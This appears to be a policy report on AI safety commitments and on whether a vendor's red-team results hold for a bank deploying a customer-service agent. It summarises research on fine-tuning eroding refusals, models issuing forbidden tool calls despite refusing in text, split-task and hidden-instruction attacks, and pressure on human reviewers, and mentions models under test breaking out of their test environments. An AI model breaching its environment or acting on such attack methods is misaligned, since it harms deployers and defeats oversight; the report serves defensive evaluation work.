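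The European Commission published the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories agree to evaluate these models with methods that can include red-teaming, and to have qualified, independent external evaluators do so as well.

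Under the Code, a developer may skip external evaluation if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. It may also do so if it started looking for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. A shortage of evaluators could therefore reduce outside testing even if every company follows the Code. The Code is still clearer than the Seoul commitments, because a company that skips external evaluation has to fit one of these two exceptions. Like the Seoul commitments, the Code covers the model and not the bank's agent.

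### The US testing framework of August 2026

The newest American testing framework is hard to compare with the others because the White House has kept its text secret. It comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how capable AI models are in cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials.

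In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. According to the order, the section that sets up this framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

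CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the administration's voluntary AI testing framework was complete. The tests measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics, or said when companies would start using the framework. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. A source told the magazine that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing, and smaller laboratories worried that the rules would favour the dominant firms.

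People who had attended White House meetings leaked some of the framework's content to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. It excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but officials told companies they were considering extending it to them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

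Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), which the US non-profit filed in court on 1 September, adds that during the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. These details come from press reports, mainly by Axios, and the filing doesn't independently confirm them.

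Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group was suing to obtain the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. It argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method. An unnamed official had told Axios that the White House did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the framework.

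The first records came out five days later. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. The records showed that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, but they revealed very little else. Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore still comes from the text of the order and from what a few people told reporters in August.

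The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy proposal dated 9 October 2026, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order also contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres act as third-party assessors and that NIST publish criteria for partners. It accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts. Those contracts would keep the assessors financially independent of developers, but not of the agencies whose standard they would be checking.

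A separate report has raised doubts about the independence of the government's own AI specialists. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at a Commerce Department centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Developers may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models, according to Protect Democracy's filing. The bureau used its export-control powers and lifted the controls on 30 June. The framework did not yet exist, so this was not a penalty under it, but a developer deciding whether to take part would find it hard to ignore. The suspension would also have disrupted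 the customers of any vendor that had built a product on one of those models.

The framework gives the bank almost no evidence about the agent, because testing how well a model can attack computers doesn't show how well it resists a customer who lies about a fee. The order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention customers such as the bank. Another section names community banks among the organisations that agencies should help to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small bank might therefore use a covered model for its own defence without seeing the government's test results.

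### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI made a further set of promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were in the first group to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

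The accord has four layers. Companies set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The concern about break-ins was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test got into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments.

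The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies have since agreed to some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. As of 6 December none of these dates had passed. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

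A company could satisfy the wording without having outsiders attack the model, because the outside party can be an "auditor or evaluator". The reports go to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to show them to customers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies have to police themselves. Critics quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, doubted that this was enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability and regulation instead. But Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate. Rugaber and colleagues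 note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

| Framework | Adversarial testing? | Bought-in systems? | Outside testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Testing in general, without naming red-teaming | Yes, through supplier controls | Outside auditors, who examine procedures |
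| Singapore's starter kit and pilot | Yes | Yes, including applications built on another company's model | Yes, in the pilot |
| Berkeley profile | Yes, as a high-priority step | Partly, by dividing duties along the supply chain | Builds on NIST's advice on independent assessors |
| US financial-sector framework | Depends on which objectives apply to the firm | Yes, following NIST's structure | Depends on which objectives apply to the firm |
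| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | No | As appropriate |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, among other methods | No | Yes, with two exceptions |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Tests of hacking ability; details undisclosed | No | Government officials |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls and monitoring, without naming red-teaming | No | An external auditor or evaluator |

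### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues examined whether companies had kept their commitments to the White House. The commitments were too general to mark as met or unmet, so the researchers broke them down into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text. Three directly concern red-teaming and cover whether a company does it internally, whether it does it externally, and whether the red-teaming addresses the listed risks. Another is whether the company reports on the adversarial testing it used to decide that a model was fit to deploy.

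With 16 companies, this made 480 pairs to score. For each pair, the team searched by hand and with an AI search service for documents that the company had released by the end of 2024. A company received 1 if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The team ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses so that companies controlled their own scores through what they chose to publish.

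The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. They are large developers with many public documents about their models, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each company publishes.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. A zero could mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security but prefers not to describe it to potential thieves. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both the secrecy and the commitment's poor fit for some companies, and recommend that future commitments be specific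 to a layer of the supply chain.

That recommendation matters to buyers. The same eight commitments applied to companies that train models and to companies, such as Salesforce, that mostly sell products to businesses. If the White House had written separate commitments for vendors, it could have included testing finished products before customers receive them.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Each indicator is scored 1 or 0, so a company with public evidence of external red-teaming gets the point whether the exercise was thorough or perfunctory. The scores also can't show whether a company changed anything because of the commitments or was already doing the same work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making such commitments on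 what they did for each one.

### Scoring the companies' safety frameworks

A December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues examined what companies had promised in their published safety frameworks, without checking whether they had carried it out. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

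Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are not comparable with the much higher ones for the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues measured companies against their own promises, while Stelling and colleagues measured the promises against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

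A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is useful evidence against the claim that better commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. It is weaker evidence that a single company could make all of them at once, since no company has tried.

One of the criteria relevant to red-teaming is open-ended testing for risks that nobody has listed in advance, and most companies scored close to zero on it. Their frameworks concentrate on set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer could follow such a framework fully and never look for the unexpected failures that red-teaming is supposed to be good at finding.

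Oversight inside the companies was also weak. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The companies qualify many important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", so an outsider could not easily show that a company had broken such a promise.

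Some frameworks have also become weaker from one version to the next without a clear explanation, so a bank that relies on its developer's framework should record which version it read. If the vendor's contract refers only to "the developer's safety framework", the developer could change what the bank relies on without asking the bank or the vendor.

The scoring criteria are open to question. Stelling and colleagues took them from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of their co-authors, and experts with a different view of good risk management might weight them differently. They concede that scoring involves judgement, that they recorded whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and that companies may not do what they have written. A company with a poor document could still have an excellent internal red team, or the reverse. The scores also concern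 catastrophic risks, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model resists ordinary fraud.

They suggest that deployers could use the assessment to see which risks they might inherit. The percentages are too coarse for this, but the team also published the quotations and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores. The bank could look up its developer's entry on open-ended red-teaming, read the quotations behind the score, and ask the vendor whether anyone has done the testing they describe.

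## Why might a vendor's test results not hold for the deployer?

Suppose the bank's vendor does share a red-team result. In the spring, its testers made 1,000 attempts to get the customer-service agent to break its rules, and two succeeded. The testers were competent and the vendor reported the result honestly. But the agent they tested could only answer questions and look up accounts, because the vendor had not yet added the refund tool. The bank needs to know whether the 0.2% attack success rate applies to the agent it is about to deploy.

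A vendor's test result describes one system under one set of conditions. It may stop applying if someone updates or replaces the model, or changes its instructions, tools or permissions. It may also fail to apply if the deployer's customers, or the people who attack the system, differ from those the testers imitated.

### Changes to the model

Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that produce a model's refusals. The training examples usually show the model answering requests rather than declining them, so fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if every example is harmless.

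Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024), they undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that the model gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on benign data.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined the benign case more systematically. They fine-tuned two small open models on two general-purpose datasets and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in training. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. This share rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, two runs that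 differed only in their seed produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. The effect mostly disappeared when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, so the main cause seems to be new content in the training data rather than the process of fine-tuning.

In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, the study closest to the bank's situation, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned open chat models on 5,000 real pairs of customer support messages about bookings. The models strongly refused 42.6% of adversarial requests on average before this training, and less than 10% afterwards. The decline was worst when the training messages still contained customers' personal details, some of which the models then revealed. A vendor that fine-tunes on a bank's chat logs would have the same problem unless it removed those details first. The models in the study had at most eight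 billion parameters, however, and larger ones may behave differently.

Other studies find smaller or mixed effects. In *SafeGene* (2026), the average attack success rate across five model families rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after fine-tuning for ordinary tasks, but fell to 28.4% when the researchers added their own safety component. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller of two Qwen3 models after medical fine-tuning, and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base model, while three others were less safe. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found no consistent direction overall, because the effect depended on the fine-tuning method and the base model.

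The largest comparison, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Benign fine-tuning often made a model safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. Some of this disagreement may come from the measurements. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. A buyer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has made a product less safe or that the earlier test results still hold.

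Adding documents for an agent to look up doesn't alter the model's parameters, but it changes what the model reads before it answers. An outdated refund policy could lead the bank's agent to promise money the bank doesn't owe. If outsiders can edit one of the documents, they could hide instructions in it. The fine-tuning studies don't measure either risk.

### Changes around the model

Developers train and test refusals mostly on text. An agent also makes tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may still issue the command.

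*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared models' written refusals with their tool calls. The study gave mock tools to six models that were current in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and attacked them in six regulated fields, including finance. All six models sometimes refused a request in writing but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When GPT-5.2's instructions encouraged it to use tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call.

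They also varied the instructions while keeping the models, tools and attacks the same. The table shows the share of attack runs in which a model made no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral instructions | With a reminder to check authorisation | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
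| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A vendor that tested GPT-5.2 with the reminder and later replaced it with a line about using tools promptly could have turned a fairly good result into a very poor one without changing the model. The percentages are harder to apply to a real product because, in most of the fields, Cartagena and Teixeira counted any call to a tool that held sensitive data as forbidden, and developers have since released newer models. Claude also scored high mostly because it avoided tools altogether. Under neutral instructions it made no calls in 74% of runs, and when the six models did use tools, they avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of runs.

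*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) put 384 harmful requests to each of five open models, first in plain chat and then with tools available. Between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The requests in the second round also named the tools, so the wording may explain some of the difference. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

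The gap is sometimes smaller. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that using tools raised the rate at which models that handle both images and text failed to refuse requests by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. Every model did worse with tools on every set of requests, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

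A vendor's results also depend on the agent's permissions. In some of their runs, Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but leaks of personal information fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. If a vendor tests an agent behind such a block and the deployer gives it wider permissions, attempts that failed in the test could succeed in use, even though the model behaves the same way.

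### Different users and cases

A test covers a sample of possible inputs, and the deployer's users may supply quite different ones. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a banking chatbot's attack success rate can mislead unless the attacks concern banking, and that it is unwise to compare different applications on success rate alone. The users' language may also differ from the test's, since Majumdar and colleagues report that most red-teaming takes place in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned three families of models on harmless data in nine languages. The results depended heavily on both the training language and the test language, and in some settings the models complied with unsafe requests four times as often as before.

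A well-documented example of a vendor's figure failing at a customer's site comes from medicine, though it concerns a prediction model's accuracy and involved no red-teaming. Epic Systems sells the records software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters, which came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

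Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

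Much of the gap came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted, because a warning is of little use by then. Singh said Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

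In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. That is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Later studies showed that the model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers had found AUCs from 0.47, no better than chance, to 0.83, which matched Epic's highest figure. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more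 common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick people.

The case shows buyers of AI agents that a vendor's honest figure can fail to hold at a new site because the vendor measured a different outcome in different people. It can't show how often this happens with red-team results or how large the error would be. Unlike sick patients, who don't adapt their symptoms to fool a model, attackers can try something else when they fail.

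### New versions

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figure for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's result held up well.

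A hospital that rejected the new version because of the 2021 study would also have been relying on an outdated test. The new results did not apply to the more than 100 organisations still using the old version in August 2025.

Even with the good result, each hospital still had to find out which alert threshold to use and how many alerts would be false. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system validate the model locally. They also note that clinicians were already using the model during the study, which may have made it look more accurate than it was.

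Unless the vendor has fixed which version of a language model its agent uses, the developer can replace the model and the buyer may not notice. An update might make the model more resistant to one kind of attack but more willing to use tools, so an old attack success rate could be too high or too low. The vendor's own retraining causes a similar problem, since Fraser and colleagues got different results from training runs with identical data and settings. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" for published models, stating that its results apply only to one specific release.

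The Epic comparison shows that versions of a product can perform very differently at the same sites, but it does not show whether an update to a language model is likely to improve or worsen its performance. Epic redesigned a statistical prediction model in response to known faults, while a developer may update a language model for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Attackers the test did not assume

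Testers have to decide which attackers to imitate. A stranger on a bank's website, a customer with an account and an employee who can edit the agent's documents have different access and want different things. A safeguard that stops the stranger may not stop the employee. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts overlook insiders. They also write that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so testers can overestimate attackers as well as underestimate them.

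Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the type of attack matters. They repeated their tool requests with added pressure or with phrasing typical of attempts to get round a model's rules. Among requests that each model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call rose from 52% to 66% for Qwen3-14B and from 29% to 35% for Mistral 7B, did not change for Llama 3.1 70B and Command R 7B, and fell from 13% to 11% for Gemma 3 27B. The smaller differences may be due to chance. It would be hard to predict from one model's result how another would respond to a more determined attacker.

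An attacker may also divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Li and colleagues in which attacks made up of individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. A test that judged each call separately would have passed many of them. At the bank, a customer might get a series of small refunds, each below the amount that requires staff approval.

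### What the bank's figure assumes

The vendor's result of two successes in 1,000 attempts depends on several assumptions. Suppose the vendor has added the refund tool, instructions for using it and the bank's refund policy since the test, but has not fine-tuned the model. Its testers wrote in English and posed as strangers trying to get account information.

| Assumption | The bank's situation | Does it hold? |
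|---|---|---|
| Nobody has fine-tuned the model since the test | The vendor says it has not | Yes, if the vendor is right |
| The agent reads the same documents | It now looks up the refund policy | No |
| The instructions, tools and permissions are the same | The agent can now issue refunds, and its instructions explain when | No |
| The test messages resemble those of the bank's customers | Some customers write in Spanish and many are disputing a fee | Only in part |
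| The developer still supplies the same version of the model | The contract does not require notice of changes | Unknown |
| The attackers are strangers seeking information | Genuine customers now have a reason to lie for money | No |
| A "success" is the failure the bank fears | In the test it meant a leaked record or a forbidden answer | No, for refunds |

The last row matters most. The agent could not issue refunds during the test, so none of the 1,000 attempts could have produced one. The bank therefore can't estimate its rate of wrongful refunds by adding a margin for the new tool to the 0.2% result, because the test did not measure wrongful refunds. The rate could be lower than 0.2% or far higher.

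Even for leaked records, the figure is less precise than it looks. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, two successes in 1,000 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Red-team attempts rarely meet those conditions, since testers reuse ideas and some try harder than others. Srivastava and colleagues add that the rate can vary from one session to the next, and suggest averaging several sessions.

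The test still has some value to the bank. The two successful attacks show how someone got past the agent's safeguards, and the bank should assume that both still work until the vendor shows it has fixed the weaknesses behind them. Adding a tool doesn't usually remove a weakness in the model or its filters. The 998 failed attacks are weaker evidence, because each failure depended on conditions that may have changed since the test.

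### When a deployer can reasonably rely on the vendor

Having every customer repeat every test would be wasteful. If 200 banks buy the same agent and each tests whether the underlying model helps people write malicious software, they'll pay 200 times for much the same answer. The developer can also run tests that no bank could. Gupta and colleagues found that the refusal signal inside a model predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well in all five models, but reading that signal requires access to the model's internals, which neither the vendor nor the bank has.

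Some findings also carry over from one model to another. Compared with neutral instructions, explicit safety instructions reduced unsafe tool use in all six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested and all five that Gupta and colleagues tested. The benefit varied widely, however. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe call fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. A vendor could reasonably adopt such instructions based on other people's tests, but would have to measure the effect on its own agent.

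A deployer can reasonably rely on a vendor's test results when the vendor tested a system that matches the deployer's in everything that could affect the risk in question. The test must also have counted the failure the deployer is worried about, and covered similar users and attackers. To check this, the deployer needs a summary that gives the version, instructions, tools and permissions used in the test, not only the success rate. It also needs some assurance that it will hear about changes.

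The vendor's test conditions don't have to match the deployer's perfectly if little can go wrong, as with a chatbot that only gives a shop's opening hours. A deployer can also limit the harm with a control that works regardless of what the model outputs, such as payment software that blocks any refund above $20 or a second refund in the same month. The deployer must then test that the control works, but this is usually easier than testing everything a customer might say to the agent.

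Cost is also a weaker excuse for skipping further testing than it may seem. Cartagena and Teixeira, who are independent researchers, paid about $120 in fees to run their whole experiment of more than 17,000 interactions. That excludes the work of designing the scenarios and checking the scoring, which would be a bank's main expense, and mock tools are simpler than a real refund system. But the bank could leave the general attacks to the vendor and concentrate on the refund tool, the new instructions and policy, Spanish-speaking customers, and customers who lie about fees.

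## What should a vendor red-team cover?

A vendor red-team should cover the product as the customer will use it, including the tools it can operate and the staff who supervise it. No test can cover everything, so the parties need a scope statement that records what the test covers, what it leaves out and which attackers it assumes. The statement matters most when several companies divide the work. If the regional bank leaves general attacks to its vendor and concentrates its own tests on refunds, each side needs to know where the other's testing stops.

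The scope statement should list the layers the testers attack, the harms they look for, and the attackers they imitate, including those attackers' access and budget. It should also list the languages and user groups covered, the version tested, what was excluded and why, and the changes that will require a new test.

### Which layers to test

Testers could attack four layers of the bank's agent: the developer's model, the vendor's product built on that model, the settings and documents the bank adds, and the human process around the agent, such as staff approval of large refunds.

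Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming neglects the system around the model, and they propose testing at two levels. The micro level is the model, and the macro level has seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the design stage, for example, a team would ask how users might game the system. During maintenance, it would ask whether frequent false alarms could lead staff to overlook a real one.

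*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier review to compare 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams, which attack computer systems to test their security. In all the AI papers, the team exploited an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses. None of the cyber papers described exploiting an AI component. Commercial teams may work more broadly than these papers suggest.

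Current practice guides mostly agree with Majumdar and colleagues that red-teaming should cover the whole system. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) tells testers to start from diagrams of the whole system and trace how information flows in and out of the model. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, covers the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use.

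For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends bypassing the model and sending commands directly to the software that controls access. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions may fail once someone has manipulated the model. At the bank, a tester would send the payment software an oversized refund order and check whether the software blocks it. The guidance also covers attacks on human oversight. Testers check whether false urgency, confusion or a long run of requests can get a reviewer to approve something they would normally reject.

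The criticism therefore applies more to some of the testing on sale than to current guidance. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a testing firm can examine a real system or only run a packaged set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model break its rules). OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* warns buyers about such "jailbreak-only" services. The bank's vendor could buy such a service and truthfully say it had red-teamed its agent.

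A vendor's test is also unlikely to cover the inception stage. The vendor has little reason to ask whether the bank should let an agent issue refunds, so the bank has to ask that before it buys.

### Harms, attackers and users

The Japan AI Safety Institute lists seven concerns that testers should address: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness. How much each one matters depends on the system. Privacy, for example, needs less attention if a product doesn't handle personal information and wasn't trained on any. The institute suggests that testers discuss possible scenarios with the product's managers, experts in the business, and security and risk staff. They can then concentrate on the attacks that are most likely to succeed or would do the most damage. For the bank, wrongful refunds and leaked account records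 would matter far more than an offensive poem.

Some harms exist only in a particular setting. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that quotes a price the dealer might have to honor. A stock list of attacks would probably not include this, so someone who knows the business has to add it.

The type of attacker that testers imitate also limits what they can find. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank testing its physical security. Lockpicks help a tester break into the building, but they may arouse suspicion if the tester is supposed to talk their way past employees. A bank that equips its testers for the wrong job may get a false sense of security.

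Sinha and colleagues recommend describing the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods as specifically as possible, based on evidence of real attacks. They note that critics have faulted jailbreak research for ignoring easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search. The bank could use its own records of refund fraud as evidence.

The statement should list the testers' level of access to each component. In a black-box test, the testers know nothing about the system's internal structure. In a white-box test they have its design, and in a grey-box test they have part of it. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that a commercial model usually allows only black-box testing, even if the testers have full details of everything around it. The statement should also include where the attack starts, since an outsider on the internet and a contractor in the office can reach different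 parts of a system.

Testing effort includes the testers' time and the number and kind of attempts. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. A vendor's "1,000 attempts" could mean 1,000 single messages or 1,000 long conversations, and the conversations would be much stronger evidence of how the system responds to a persistent customer.

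Testing in only one language can also miss failures. Srivastava and colleagues cite JailBench, a set of Chinese-language attacks that exposed weaknesses English-centred tests had missed. Majumdar and colleagues add that communities differ in how they experience AI systems and what they consider harmful. Translating the vendor's English attacks into Spanish would therefore be a start, but the bank would also want Spanish-speaking testers who know how its customers complain about a fee.

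### Versions, exclusions and retests

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration that customers will use. Attacks should go through the whole application so that the test includes its filters. Testing the live system would guarantee that the setup matches what customers use, but the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that this could slow the service, trigger its defences or, if the system learns from its users, degrade it. A test copy avoids these problems but may behave differently. The scope statement should say whether the testers used the live system or a copy, and identify the version of each component.

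The statement should also list what the test excluded. The OWASP AI Exchange says that "coverage gaps are findings". The buyer can use the reason for each gap to decide what to do about it. If the developer's terms forbid testers from overloading its service, the bank could ask the developer for its own results. If the testers skipped refunds because the tool wasn't ready, the bank should wait for another test or run one itself.

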